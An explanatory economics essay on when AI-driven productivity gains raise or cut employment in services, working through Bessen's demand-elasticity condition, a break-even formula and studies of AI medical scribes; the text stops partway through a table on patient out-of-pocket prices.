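# When AI Productivity Gains in Services Raise Employment, and How to Judge It

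## When a cheaper service needs more workers

The number of people a service employs depends on how much of it customers buy and how many hours of work each unit takes. Artificial intelligence (AI) reduces the hours each unit takes. A radiologist whose software drafts the report can read more scans in a day, and a lawyer whose software reviews routine documents can take on more clients. When labour productivity (output per hour worked) rises, the same volume of service needs fewer people. But if the saving makes the service cheaper, customers may buy more, and if they buy enough more, employers end up with more staff than before. Productivity gains have led to both larger and smaller workforces, sometimes in the same industry a century apart.

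In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that steam engines that burned less coal for each job led people to burn more coal overall. He wrote that expecting economical use to cut consumption was "wholly a confusion of ideas", in a chapter that *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) credits as a pioneering insight of ecological economics. Economists now speak of the Jevons paradox whenever using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it, though greater efficiency does not always have this effect. John Maynard Keynes, in 1936, thought the coal argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according to the same article.

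Applied to hours of work instead of coal, the paradox is that employers may want more hours when each hour produces more. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that this requires demand for the work to respond strongly to price and the human part of the work to be hard for technology to replace. The second condition is easy to miss in the coal example, because a more efficient steam engine still burns coal, whereas a sufficiently good program may need no human hours at all.

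Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy for each 1 per cent fall in price, written here as a positive number. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 per cent price cut raises the quantity sold by roughly 5 per cent. Economists call demand elastic when the figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

### Which headcount

Headcount is the number of people employed in an occupation or a sector, and whether AI raises it can depend on which of the two is measured. Suppose AI halves the time paralegals spend on each case, and this brings law firms more clients. The number of paralegals may fall while law firms' total employment rises, and national employment may hardly change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern within and between firms in data from 2010 to 2023. Demand for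 labour fell in the tasks and occupations most exposed to AI, but the firms that adopted AI became more productive and wanted more labour elsewhere, so the overall effect on employment was modest. Most of those years came before today's language models, which limits how far the finding applies to them.

A cheaper service can also raise employment elsewhere in the economy, because buyers who don't want more of it can spend the savings on other things. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) make this point in *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, but they caution that most economic models compare the economy before and after a technology and leave out the unemployment, mismatched skills and sticky wages in between. New restaurant jobs do little for a radiographer whose job disappears. So an argument that AI won't cause mass unemployment doesn't show whether a particular service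 will employ more people or fewer.

A count of workers can mislead in two ways. First, hours can change while headcount stays the same. If everyone in an office goes from 40 hours a week to 36, the office does a tenth less paid work with the same number of workers. Second, employers can redraw jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a hospital that splits the radiologist's role between a clinician who consults with other doctors and a specialist who monitors the AI. Official statistics would then record fewer radiologists, though part of the work had only moved to a new job title. Gans treats the redrawing of jobs as one of several reasons why exposure to AI is a poor predictor of job loss.

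### Bessen's condition

James Bessen, who directs a technology policy programme at Boston University's law school, worked out when productivity raises employment in the industry where it occurs. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts from a cloth trade in which labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price down to that cost. Write q for output, L for labour, A for labour productivity, w for the wage and p for the price. Then:

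q = A × L

p = w / A

Customers buy an amount D(p) that depends on the price, and the trade produces what they buy, so:

L = D(p) / A

If productivity rises by 1 per cent, the price falls by 1 per cent and customers buy ε per cent more, where ε (epsilon) is the price elasticity of demand. Each yard of cloth takes 1 per cent less labour, so the labour the trade needs changes by ε − 1 per cent. Headcount rises if ε is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it equals 1.

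Because p = w / A, labour also equals p × D(p) / w, which is customers' total spending on cloth divided by the wage. This form is often easier to check. With a steady wage, cheaper cloth means more cloth workers only if customers buy enough extra yards to raise their total spending on cloth.

Imas gives a simple example in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Ten workers make one calculator each per day, and a new method lets each of them make ten. If shoppers still want about ten calculators a day, the firm keeps one worker and dismisses nine. To keep all ten, it has to sell a hundred. If the price falls to a tenth, as it would under Bessen's assumptions, selling a hundred requires a demand elasticity of exactly 1. The speed of improvement does not determine whether employment rises or falls, but faster improvement causes larger losses when demand is inelastic and larger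 gains when it is elastic.

Bessen then applied the condition to two centuries of American manufacturing. *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, the longer paper behind the estimates, compares consumption per head of cotton cloth, steel and motor vehicles with labour productivity. Bessen used productivity in place of price because the productivity records went back further and varied less with booms and slumps. For cotton and steel, Bessen checked that productivity tracked the ratio of wages to prices. The elasticities at the two ends of the fitted curves were as follows.

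| Industry | Early year | Elasticity | Late year | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | 1995 | 0.02 |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | 1982 | 0.16 |
| Motor vehicles | 1910 | 6.77 | 2007 | 0.15 |

On these figures, a 1 per cent gain in productivity in 1810 raised cloth sales by about 2.1 per cent and cloth employment by about 1.1 per cent. By 1995 the same gain barely changed sales and cut employment by nearly 1 per cent. Actual employment followed the same pattern. Over the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton rose almost thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Between 1958 and 2011, production jobs fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in American broadwoven textiles, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in primary steel. Imports explain some of these losses, mostly from the mid-1990s on.

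The elasticities are, as Bessen says, "very rough estimates", because each comes from the end of a curve, where there are data on only one side. The cloth series stops in 1995 and the steel series in 1982 because after those dates Americans imported so much finished clothing and machinery that sales of cloth and steel no longer captured what people consumed. Productivity may also respond to demand (a boom can bring less efficient plants back into use), and a statistical test gave weak evidence of this for cotton and cars. Bessen's defence, which seems fair, is that the aim was to predict employment, which the curves do well, rather than to estimate each coefficient precisely. The estimate of 6.77 for cars is too rough to rely on, but the drop in the elasticities from well above 1 to well below it does not depend on their exact values.

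### Why demand runs out

Between 1810 and 1995, demand for cotton cloth became less sensitive to price because people had fewer unmet uses for it, not because cotton itself changed. In the early nineteenth century, Bessen notes, the average adult had one set of clothing, so when cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set and then a third. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and were using fabric on furniture and windows, so a further price cut increased demand only a little.

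The reasoning goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that when stone gets cheaper, people find new uses for it, such as replacing brick in buildings or paving roads. People buy a thing for each use that is worth more to them than its price. In a simple example with 100 possible uses, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, people buy for 20 uses at a price of 80 dollars. If the price falls by one dollar, or 1.25 per cent, they buy for 21, or 5 per cent more, so the elasticity is 4. The elasticity is 1 at a price of 50 dollars and 0.25 at 20 dollars, where 80 of the 100 uses are already served.

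When the wage is steady, total spending determines headcount. With the same numbers, total spending is 1,600 dollars at a price of 80, 2,500 at a price of 50, and 1,600 again at 20. Productivity growth that steadily lowers the price will therefore first add workers and then shed them. Economists call this pattern an inverted U, and Bessen proved that it arises for several common distributions of values (normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform), provided the price starts high enough.

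To judge a service today, we need to know where it is on that path. Large unmet need at the current price suggests an elasticity above 1, while little unmet need suggests one far below 1. But need can also go unmet because patients cannot get an appointment or because an insurer refuses to pay, and a lower price does not help those people. Bessen supposes that health care is among the services where demand might still be highly elastic, but economists who have measured how patients respond to price mostly find elasticities closer to 0.2. Even where demand is elastic now, it can become inelastic later, because each price cut uses up some of the unmet demand. Bessen therefore limited the argument to ten or twenty years ahead.

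### When labour is only part of the cost

In Bessen's cloth trade, a 1 per cent gain in productivity lowers the price by 1 per cent. In most services the price falls by less. The cost of a hospital scan includes the machine, the building, the technician and the billing office as well as the radiologist, and software that saves radiologists' time doesn't reduce the other costs. The hospital or the insurer may also keep part of the saving.

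Two fractions measure this. The labour share of cost is the fraction of a service's total cost that pays for the work AI is saving. If the software saves doctors' time, the share includes doctors' pay but not nurses' pay. Pass-through is the fraction of a cost saving that reaches the buyer as a lower price.

Suppose AI cuts the hours needed per unit of service by a small percentage s. Cost per unit falls by s × labour share. The price falls by s × labour share × pass-through. Buyers take more, by that amount times the elasticity. Headcount falls by s because each unit needs less work, and rises by the increase in sales. The two cancel when:

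break-even elasticity = 1 / (labour share of cost × pass-through)

The break-even elasticity is the price elasticity of demand at which a productivity gain leaves headcount unchanged. If labour is the whole cost and buyers get the whole saving, it is 1, which is Bessen's condition. If labour is half the cost and buyers still get the whole saving, it is 2. If labour is a quarter of the cost and buyers get half the saving, it is 8, higher than any elasticity in Bessen's table, including the one for cars in the years of the first assembly lines. If the price doesn't change, no elasticity is high enough, and headcount can grow only for reasons other than price.

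For larger savings the percentages no longer add up neatly, so it is worth doing one case exactly. Let AI cut hours per unit by 30 per cent, let labour be half the cost, and let the whole saving reach the buyer. The price falls by 15 per cent, to 0.85 of what it was. Each unit now takes 0.7 of the old hours, so headcount holds steady only if sales rise to 1 / 0.7, or 1.43 times their old level. Assume the elasticity stays constant as the price falls; then sales rise by a factor of 0.85 to the power of minus ε, and the break-even value is:

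ε = ln(1 / 0.7) / ln(1 / 0.85) = 0.357 / 0.163 ≈ 2.2

The small-saving formula would have given 2.0, which is close enough for most purposes. Other elasticities give these results:

| Price elasticity | Change in sales | Change in headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +3% | −28% |
| 1 | +18% | −18% |
| 2.2 | +43% | about 0 |
| 3 | +63% | +14% |

With a price elasticity of demand of 0.2, roughly what economists have measured for medical care, extra demand offsets about 2 percentage points of a 30 per cent job loss. If only half the saving reaches buyers, the price falls by 7.5 per cent and the elasticity needed to keep employment unchanged rises from 2.2 to 4.6.

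A 30 per cent cut in hours is large by present standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment, reports productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces, which means 13 to 23 per cent fewer hours per unit. Those experiments mostly timed single tasks, and a whole service involves many.

In the row for an elasticity of 1, employment falls in the occupation AI helps but need not fall in the sector. Sales rise 18 per cent, so the staff whose work AI does not touch grow by 18 per cent, while the occupation AI helps shrinks by 18 per cent. If those other staff made up all the remaining cost and earned the same pay, the sector's headcount would not change. Someone looking only at the sector would then report that AI had not reduced employment, despite the fall in the occupation.

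### What the condition leaves out

AI has a cost of its own. In a passage on *Quotes, data and comments*, a page of extracts from *The Coal Question*, Jevons warns readers not to overlook the price and upkeep of a more complicated steam engine. If the AI system in the worked case adds 5 per cent of the old unit cost through licence fees, computing and the time staff spend checking its output, the price falls by 10 per cent instead of 15, and the break-even elasticity rises from 2.2 to 3.4.

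A service that becomes more accurate, faster or better suited to the customer may sell more at the same price. AI can improve quality through what Gans and Avi Goldfarb call the focus mechanism, in which workers relieved of routine tasks give more attention to the rest and do them better. If hours per unit fall 30 per cent, sales must grow 43 per cent to keep total hours the same. At an elasticity of 0.2, the lower price would provide about 3 points of that growth. Better quality, alone or with other sources of demand, would have to provide the other 40.

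Waiting time matters wherever a queue rather than price rations a service. If AI lets doctors at a clinic with a six-month waiting list see more patients each day, the clinic can keep them all busy without cutting its price. The effect lasts until the clinic has seen everyone on the list and everyone who stayed off it because the wait was so long.

As incomes rise, buyers want more of some services. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one per cent rise in buyers' income. Growing incomes can raise headcount while AI lowers it. Wages also change, as in Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of labour-intensive services to become more expensive relative to other things. Gans adds that automation can change wages within the occupation. If AI takes over the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for the rest, so pay may rise while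 headcount falls. The reverse can happen if AI takes over the hard tasks.

The condition applies only if employers can find the extra workers they want. In medicine and law, licences and training places limit who may do the work, and public budgets or insurers' rules limit how much of it anyone will pay for. These limits can stop headcount rising even when elasticity is high. They can also protect existing workers, since a country short of radiologists can absorb a large productivity gain before any radiologist loses work.

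This approach assumes that AI helps people do the job. Bessen points out that once AI does the entire job, demand no longer matters for employment, because the machine does any extra work customers buy. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. That record is reassuring about past technology but is weaker evidence about AI, which can take on far more of an office job than the computers of 2010 could. Imas argues that jobs with few tasks are most at risk, because automating the last task lets a firm stop paying the worker altogether. On this view, a long-haul trucker who mostly drives is more at risk than a consultant with eight different duties, whatever the usual exposure scores suggest.

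### What happens when AI fills the job itself

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates the effect of demand when AI competes for whole positions. It uses a search-and-matching model, a standard labour-market model in which vacancies and job seekers take time to find each other. The model has 300 human job seekers and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. AI systems apply for jobs at 70 per cent of the human wage in the main version, and each applies to five firms per period, compared with about one for a human. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, add a position when they expect it to cover its cost, and dismiss a human when a suitable AI would save more than the dismissal costs. Fofanah ran each setting 30 times with AI and 30 times without, and compared the paired runs.

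| Elasticity of demand facing each firm | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Fewer humans employed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Displacement was large when the elasticity of demand was 1.5, almost gone at 4, and too small to distinguish from zero at 8. AI ended up with about a third of the work at every elasticity, so elastic demand saved human jobs by making the firms grow.

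Human workers lose out in Fofanah's model at elasticities of 1.5 and 2, where Bessen's cloth workers would have gained. Bessen's machines make each worker more productive, so every extra sale needs some human labour. Fofanah's AI systems take positions, so when a firm expands, some of the new jobs go to AI. These results put numbers on the earlier requirement about replacing the human part. Unemployment rose by 9.2 points when AI cost as much as a human, but by 4.1 points when it cost 70 per cent of the wage. Expensive AI gave firms little reason to grow, yet it still won many of the openings because it applied for so many. Technology that replaces workers while saving little money is the worst case for employment in this model and in the break-even formula, since a saving that never reaches the price creates no extra demand.

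These results come from a model, not from observed markets. Fofanah writes that the parameters are stylized and that the results "put no numbers on real markets"; wages never adjust, and every decision follows simple rules. The elasticities also describe demand facing one firm, which is usually far more elastic than demand for a service as a whole, because one firm can take customers from another. A reader who knows that demand for a whole service has an elasticity of 0.5 therefore cannot look up the effect on employment in that table. Models of this family also disagree widely. Wang and Wong (2026), in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, fitted a different search model to American data and found that productivity tripled while employment fell by 23 per cent, with half of that loss coming within five years. The same model has another long-run state in which AI keeps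 improving without limit and employment rises.

### The steps in order

To judge a particular service, work through the following, and keep the occupation and the sector apart throughout.

1. Measure how many hours AI saves across the whole service, per finished case or patient, after adding the time people spend checking its output.
2. Find the labour share of cost for the work AI saves, subtract AI's own cost, and check how much of what is left reaches the buyer as a lower price. These give the break-even elasticity.
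3. Estimate how far demand responds to price, and set that figure against the break-even one. Add any response to better quality or shorter waits.
4. Look at earlier technologies that cut labour in the same field, and see what happened to volume and headcount.
5. Check who may legally do the extra work, and how quickly training can supply more of them.
6. Check whether budgets or insurers' rules cap the volume whatever patients or clients want.
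7. Allow for rising wages and incomes, which change demand over the years even without AI.
8. State the result as a change in headcount and in hours, over a named period, for the occupation and then for the sector.

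## Measure the labour saved across the whole service

Claims about AI's speed usually concern one task, such as drafting a note, while headcount depends on all the hours behind a finished service. To get from one to the other, let f be the task's share of those hours, and let AI do the task k times faster. Then:

share of hours saved = f × (1 − 1/k)

If a task takes 20 per cent of a service's hours and AI does it five times faster, it now takes 4 per cent of the old total, so the saving is 16 per cent. At ten times faster, the saving is 18 per cent. Even if AI did the task instantly, the saving would be only 20 per cent. To save more, AI would have to take on some of the other 80 per cent of the work. Computer engineers call the same limit Amdahl's law.

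Staff rarely save the full 16 per cent, because they use the tool in only some cases and have to check what it produces. If they use it in 60 per cent of cases, and checking takes 3 per cent of the old hours in those cases, the saving is 0.6 × (16 − 3), or 7.8 per cent.

The percentage of labour saved also depends on whose hours are counted. Suppose a clinic visit takes 24 minutes of a doctor's time and a combined 36 minutes from the nurse, the receptionist and the billing clerk. Saving 16 per cent of the doctor's time frees a little under 4 minutes, or 6.4 per cent of the total staff time for the visit. The 6.4 per cent figure is the one for judging jobs across the clinic, while 16 per cent applies to doctors' jobs alone.

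### The next bottleneck

Saved hours lead to extra patients only if everything else a visit needs can keep up. In the same clinic, one doctor and one nurse each work 480 minutes a day. At 24 minutes a visit, the doctor can see 20 patients. With AI, the doctor needs about 20 minutes and could see 23. But the nurse spends 22 minutes on each patient, taking measurements, going through consent forms and getting the room ready, and can handle only 21. The tool saves 16 per cent of the doctor's time, but the clinic can see only 5 per cent more patients. To see 23, it would have to hire another nurse.

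Time savings also come in pieces too small to use. Much of the evidence on this comes from AI scribes, or ambient scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the visit note. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed consultations and found that the software cut documentation by 42.7 seconds per consultation, while total consultation time did not change. That adds up to 21 minutes over 30 consultations, but a practice could use it to fit in another patient only by shortening its appointment slots.

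The time saved can also be spent on the rest of the visit. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* describes simulated primary care visits in which documentation fell from 36.3 per cent of the visit to 11.2 per cent. If the rest of the visit had taken as long as before, visits would have been about 28 per cent shorter. They were shorter on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

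### Why tasks in a job hang together

The standard account of linked tasks is the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When one failed step spoils the result, the chance of overall success is the chances of success at each step multiplied together. A service with ten steps that each go right 95 per cent of the time succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time.

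If AI raises the success rate of nine of the steps to 99 per cent and a person still does the tenth, perfecting that tenth step adds 4.6 percentage points to the success rate of the whole service, up from 3.2 before. Careful human work is now worth more, so it makes sense for the worker to spend the freed time on it, and the hours behind each finished service fall by less than the formula predicts. If an unreliable AI instead does one of the ten steps and gets it right 80 per cent of the time, the success rate of the whole drops from 60 to 50 per cent, and the employer has to pay someone to check the work.

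The argument is weaker for work made up of separate items, such as customer questions, because one bad answer does not spoil the next. Even where the argument holds, workers are protected only while some step still needs a person.

In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong describe most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*). So it matters whether an employer can separate a task from the rest of the job. Medical note-taking can be only partly separated. In the general practice study, the summaries often missed non-verbal cues, and the doctors had to review every summary.

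Hampole and colleagues measured how this affects employment. They used online résumés to identify which AI applications each firm had built, then scored how closely those applications resembled each task in each occupation. Firms choose where to use AI, which makes comparisons hard to interpret, so they relied on differences in how many AI graduates came from the universities where each firm usually recruits.

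An occupation's share of a firm's employment depended on its mean exposure, which is the average score across its tasks, and on concentration, which is the degree to which the exposure falls on a few of them. A rise of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in mean exposure cut that share by about 14.5 per cent over five years, while a rise of the same size in concentration increased it by about 7.5 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, even a modest chatbot that does a bit of everything a customer service agent does will reduce the demand for agents. In another, software that files expense reports frees employees for the rest of their work.

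If the two effects add, an occupation one standard deviation above average in both mean exposure and concentration would lose about 7 per cent of its share, half the loss that its mean exposure alone suggests. Exposure to current language models is probably less concentrated, which would make the offset smaller.

### What AI note-taking saved doctors

For doctors, an AI scribe is a concentrated form of exposure to AI because it takes over only one task. It is easy to study because electronic health records log how long clinicians spend in them.

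There are two randomized trials of AI scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product, Nabla, or no scribe for two months. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) had 66 clinicians in the University of Wisconsin's clinics start using a scribe in three waves, in random order. Both trials looked at writing time and well-being, so the evidence on patient numbers comes from larger studies without random assignment.

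The biggest study is *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe between June 2023 and August 2025, and compared the change among adopters with the change among the other clinicians. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison among 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The two studies are not independent, because UCSF is also one of the five systems in the larger one.

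| Study | Time on notes | Visits per week | Work outside scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | −9.5% with Nabla, no clear change with DAX Copilot | – | – |
| Afshar and Baumann | −20 minutes per 8-hour day | – | no clear change |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | −16 minutes per 8 hours of scheduled patients (−10%) | +0.49 (+1.7%) | no clear change |
| Holmgren and colleagues | – | +0.80 | – |

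Doctors with a scribe saw one extra patient every two weeks. At that rate, a clinic with 60 doctors could handle the same number of visits with 59.

The measured 1.7 per cent gain in visits is close to what the time saved would predict. Before adoption, clinicians in the five-system study did about 3.5 hours of record-keeping outside the schedule for every 8 hours of scheduled patients, about 11.5 hours in all. Documentation took 2.7 of those hours, or 23 per cent, so cutting it by 10 per cent saves 2.3 per cent of the total. Clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, so total record time fell by 13.4 minutes instead of 16, a saving of 1.9 per cent.

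The match may be partly luck, because it does not hold within each group. Primary care clinicians saved about 27 minutes on notes, which Rotenstein called "actually a big deal" in TechTarget, but they did not see significantly more patients. Medical specialists saved 12.5 minutes and added 0.67 visits a week. Primary care clinicians' work outside scheduled hours did not clearly fall either, so the saved time presumably went into the visits themselves or into duties the record does not time.

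No institution in the five-system study required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, and neither did UCSF in its own study. The figures therefore reflect what doctors chose to do with the time, and a clinic that shortened its slots might get more. Jennifer Goldman, an executive at Memorial Healthcare System in Florida, reports 6 per cent more appointments a day about a year after adoption, according to Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*. That figure has no comparison group, but Memorial may be closer to an ordinary practice than the academic systems are, because academic clinicians see few patients. Rotenstein and colleagues' firmest estimates also cover only the first five months after adoption, and the tools have improved since the data ended.

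Low use holds the averages down. Only about a third of the adopters used the scribe for at least half of their visits, and that group saved 27 minutes and added one visit a week. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 73 seconds per patient, or 28 per cent of documentation time. This would come to 24 minutes over a 20-patient shift if doctors used the scribe for every patient, but they used it for 18 per cent, so the saving is between 4 and 5 minutes.

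Doctors with a scribe also billed more. Across the five systems, the increase was 167 dollars a month per clinician. At UCSF it was 1.81 relative value units a week (the units Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, uses to price doctors' work), which UCSF reports as a 5.8 per cent increase. Part of the UCSF gain came from billing more for each visit, which raises revenue without adding care that would require more staff.

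The evidence that clinicians go home earlier is weak. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3 minutes per 8 hours of scheduled patients in the five-system study and by 11 minutes a day in the Wisconsin trial. The first result was not statistically significant, and the second was no longer significant after the researchers removed extreme readings. Some groups did better, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who cut about 20 minutes.

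Even a clear fall in evening work might not change headcount. Jeffery Talbert, who chairs a department of AI and health at the Medical College of Georgia, described the "1.2-FTE problem" in testimony for a committee of the US House of Representatives. Employers hire a clinician as one full-time worker but get the work of 1.2, because paperwork runs into evenings and weekends. When AI removes an unpaid hour, the doctor benefits but the employer's wage bill does not change. In *Building an AI-Ready America*, Talbert also argues that less paperwork gives hospitals more capacity without more staff. The studies support this, but so far the extra capacity is under 2 per cent.

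### The people who used to write the notes

Some doctors already had a human scribe, who often listened in remotely. Documentation is nearly the whole job for these scribes. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system extended the software to 556 clinicians, and the number using a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35. Spending on those scribes fell by $4.4 million.

Most of the labour the software saved may therefore have been scribes' rather than doctors'. A study that times only the doctors finds a saving of 20 minutes a day and misses the work scribes lost. Afshar and Baumann count the clinicians who gave up a scribe, not the scribes who lost work, and some of those scribes may have found other clients. But it is hard to doubt that scribes lost work overall, and Talbert, who is otherwise optimistic about health care jobs, lists medical scribes among the occupations at risk.

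### From one task to all of health care

Some economists have tried to add up such savings across a whole health system. Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* that, with existing technology, wider use of AI could save 5 to 10 per cent of US health spending, or 200 to 360 billion dollars a year in 2019 dollars. Nikhil Sahni and the Harvard economist David Cutler, who both worked on that paper, returned to the subject in August 2026 in *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending* (Sahni, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2026).

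In September a further article led by Sahni set out ways to keep US health spending below 20 per cent of national income in 2034, which would require cutting 242 billion dollars from current projections. AI would provide more than 60 per cent of the article's maximum saving, according to *A critical look at what initiatives can control US health care spending* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes about employers' health insurance, doubts that estimate, partly because providers are now using AI to justify higher bills and may keep what they save on administration.

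These figures can't be converted directly into jobs, because they estimate the dollars AI could save if hospitals and insurers adopted it widely. Preventing a hospital stay reduces work for different people than cutting billing costs does, and some of the savings would come from spending on things other than labour. Sahni and colleagues put administration at nearly a quarter of US health spending, so clerical staff, not clinicians, would probably account for a large part of any hours saved.

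### Mistaking a task speed-up for a job forecast

The common error is to treat the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, or the speed at which it does one of them, as the share of workers who will lose their jobs. Comparing the output a forecast implies for each remaining worker with measured output exposes this error. Someone who turns a 10 per cent cut in note-writing into 10 per cent fewer doctors is assuming that each remaining doctor will see 11 per cent more patients, but the measured gain was 1.7 per cent.

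Summaries can also report a saving in the wrong unit. The five-system study found a saving of 16 minutes per 8 hours of scheduled patients, but 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time* reports it as 16 minutes per visit. At that rate, ten visits would save 160 minutes, which is all the time these clinicians spent on documentation per 8 hours of scheduled patients.

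Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable without a control group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites a study of 3,442 physicians in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes a visit for those with an AI scribe and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for those without one, so the scribe's own contribution was closer to 12 seconds than 30. Such comparisons can also understate the benefit. In the five-system study, adopters' visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 a week after the scribes arrived, but other clinicians' visits fell further. A manager looking only at the adopters would have concluded that the software reduced output.

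People tend to overestimate the time they save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in which most clinicians said they saved hours a week on work outside clinic, but logs showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that after 30 days with a scribe, more clinicians agreed that they could fit in an extra patient if the need was urgent. Burnout in the same group fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent. Lower burnout could keep some doctors from quitting, which would affect staffing over several years, but it is weak evidence of how many patients they see now.

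Exposure scores need a different check because they don't measure time. They show how closely a job's tasks resemble what AI can do, but leave out how often anyone uses the tool, how long checking takes, and whether the hours saved fall on one task or all of them. Hampole and colleagues compared their predictions with actual changes in American occupations' shares of employment. Even after they allowed for concentration and for the growth of the firms that adopted AI, exposure explained about 14 per cent of the differences in those changes.

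## Check whether the saving lowers what the buyer pays

Saving hours makes a service cheaper to produce, but it brings in more customers only if some of the saving reaches them as a lower price or a shorter wait. The break-even formula counts the price reduction as pass-through, and its size depends largely on how the price is set. A laser eye clinic sets its own price, a private insurer and a hospital negotiate one, and Medicare publishes an administered fee (a price set by a public payer's schedule rather than by competition) that doctors can accept or refuse.

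### Where patients pay cash

A clinic whose patients pay the whole bill can win customers by charging less. If it has many rivals, competition pushes the price down towards cost and patients get nearly all of the saving. A clinic with no rival keeps more of it. Suppose 100 people might want a treatment, and the most each would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars. If treating one person costs the clinic 40 dollars, its most profitable price is 70, and it treats 30 people. If AI cuts the cost to 30 dollars, the best price is 65 and it treats 35. Patients get 5 of the 10 dollars saved on each treatment, a pass-through of 50 per cent.

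Most US health insurance doesn't cover laser eye surgery (LASIK) or cosmetic surgery, so these are the usual places to look for a working price mechanism in medicine. *Self-Pay Markets in Health Care* (Tu and May, 2007) compared several services that patients pay for themselves and found active price shopping only for LASIK.

LASIK cost roughly 2,000 dollars an eye in the late 1990s and about the same two decades later, according to surveys by the research firm Market Scope. Consumer prices rose by about half in between, so the real price fell by about a third, and the lasers improved. Even so, the number of procedures peaked at 1.4 million in 2007 and then fell by half, according to *Macroeconomic landscape of refractive surgery in the United States* (Corcoran, 2015). The recession that began that winter probably explains part of the drop, since people can put off an operation that replaces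 their glasses. Still, the lower real price was not enough to keep LASIK surgeons busy.

Cosmetic procedures look more encouraging. In a 2017 post for the American Enterprise Institute, the economist Mark Perry calculated that the average price of 20 common procedures rose 32 per cent between 1998 and 2016, while consumer prices rose 47 per cent and the price of medical services roughly doubled. Over a similar period, the number of surgical procedures also roughly doubled, and the number of non-surgical ones, such as injections, grew several times over.

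Most of that growth must have come from new products (American regulators approved Botox for frown lines in 2002), higher incomes and changing fashion, because prices fell too little to explain it. Relative to other consumer prices, cosmetic procedures became only about 10 per cent cheaper. For that alone to double the number of operations, the price elasticity of demand would have to be above 6, close to Bessen's rough figure for cars in 1910. The cash markets are decent evidence that prices can grow more slowly when patients pay directly and compare prices, but poor evidence of how much more care people buy as a result.

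### Fees that insurers negotiate

Most working-age Americans have private insurance, and their insurers agree fees with hospitals and doctors in contracts that often run for several years. A hospital whose costs fall mid-contract keeps the whole saving until the next negotiation. How much it passes on after that depends on bargaining power. Cooper, Craig and colleagues (2019) found in *The Price Ain't Right?* that hospitals with no nearby competitor charged private insurers about 12 per cent more than hospitals with at least four rivals. This suggests that a dominant hospital would also keep more of any saving from AI.

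Private fees also follow Medicare's. *In the Shadow of a Giant* (2017), by Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb, studied a large change in what Medicare paid for surgery relative to other care and found that a $1 rise in a Medicare fee raised the matching private fee by $1.16. So if Medicare keeps a fee the same after AI cuts the cost of the service, private insurers have one less reason to lower theirs.

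An insurer that gets a lower fee may pass the saving on to everyone who buys the policy through lower premiums the following year, which does little to raise demand. A patient deciding whether to book a scan has already paid the premium and looks at what the scan itself will cost.

### What the patient sees

The out-of-pocket price, which is what the patient pays at the time of care, depends on the insurance terms. In the earlier example, a 30 per cent cut in hours lowers the price from 100 to 85 dollars.

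| The patient's terms | Pays before | Pays after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
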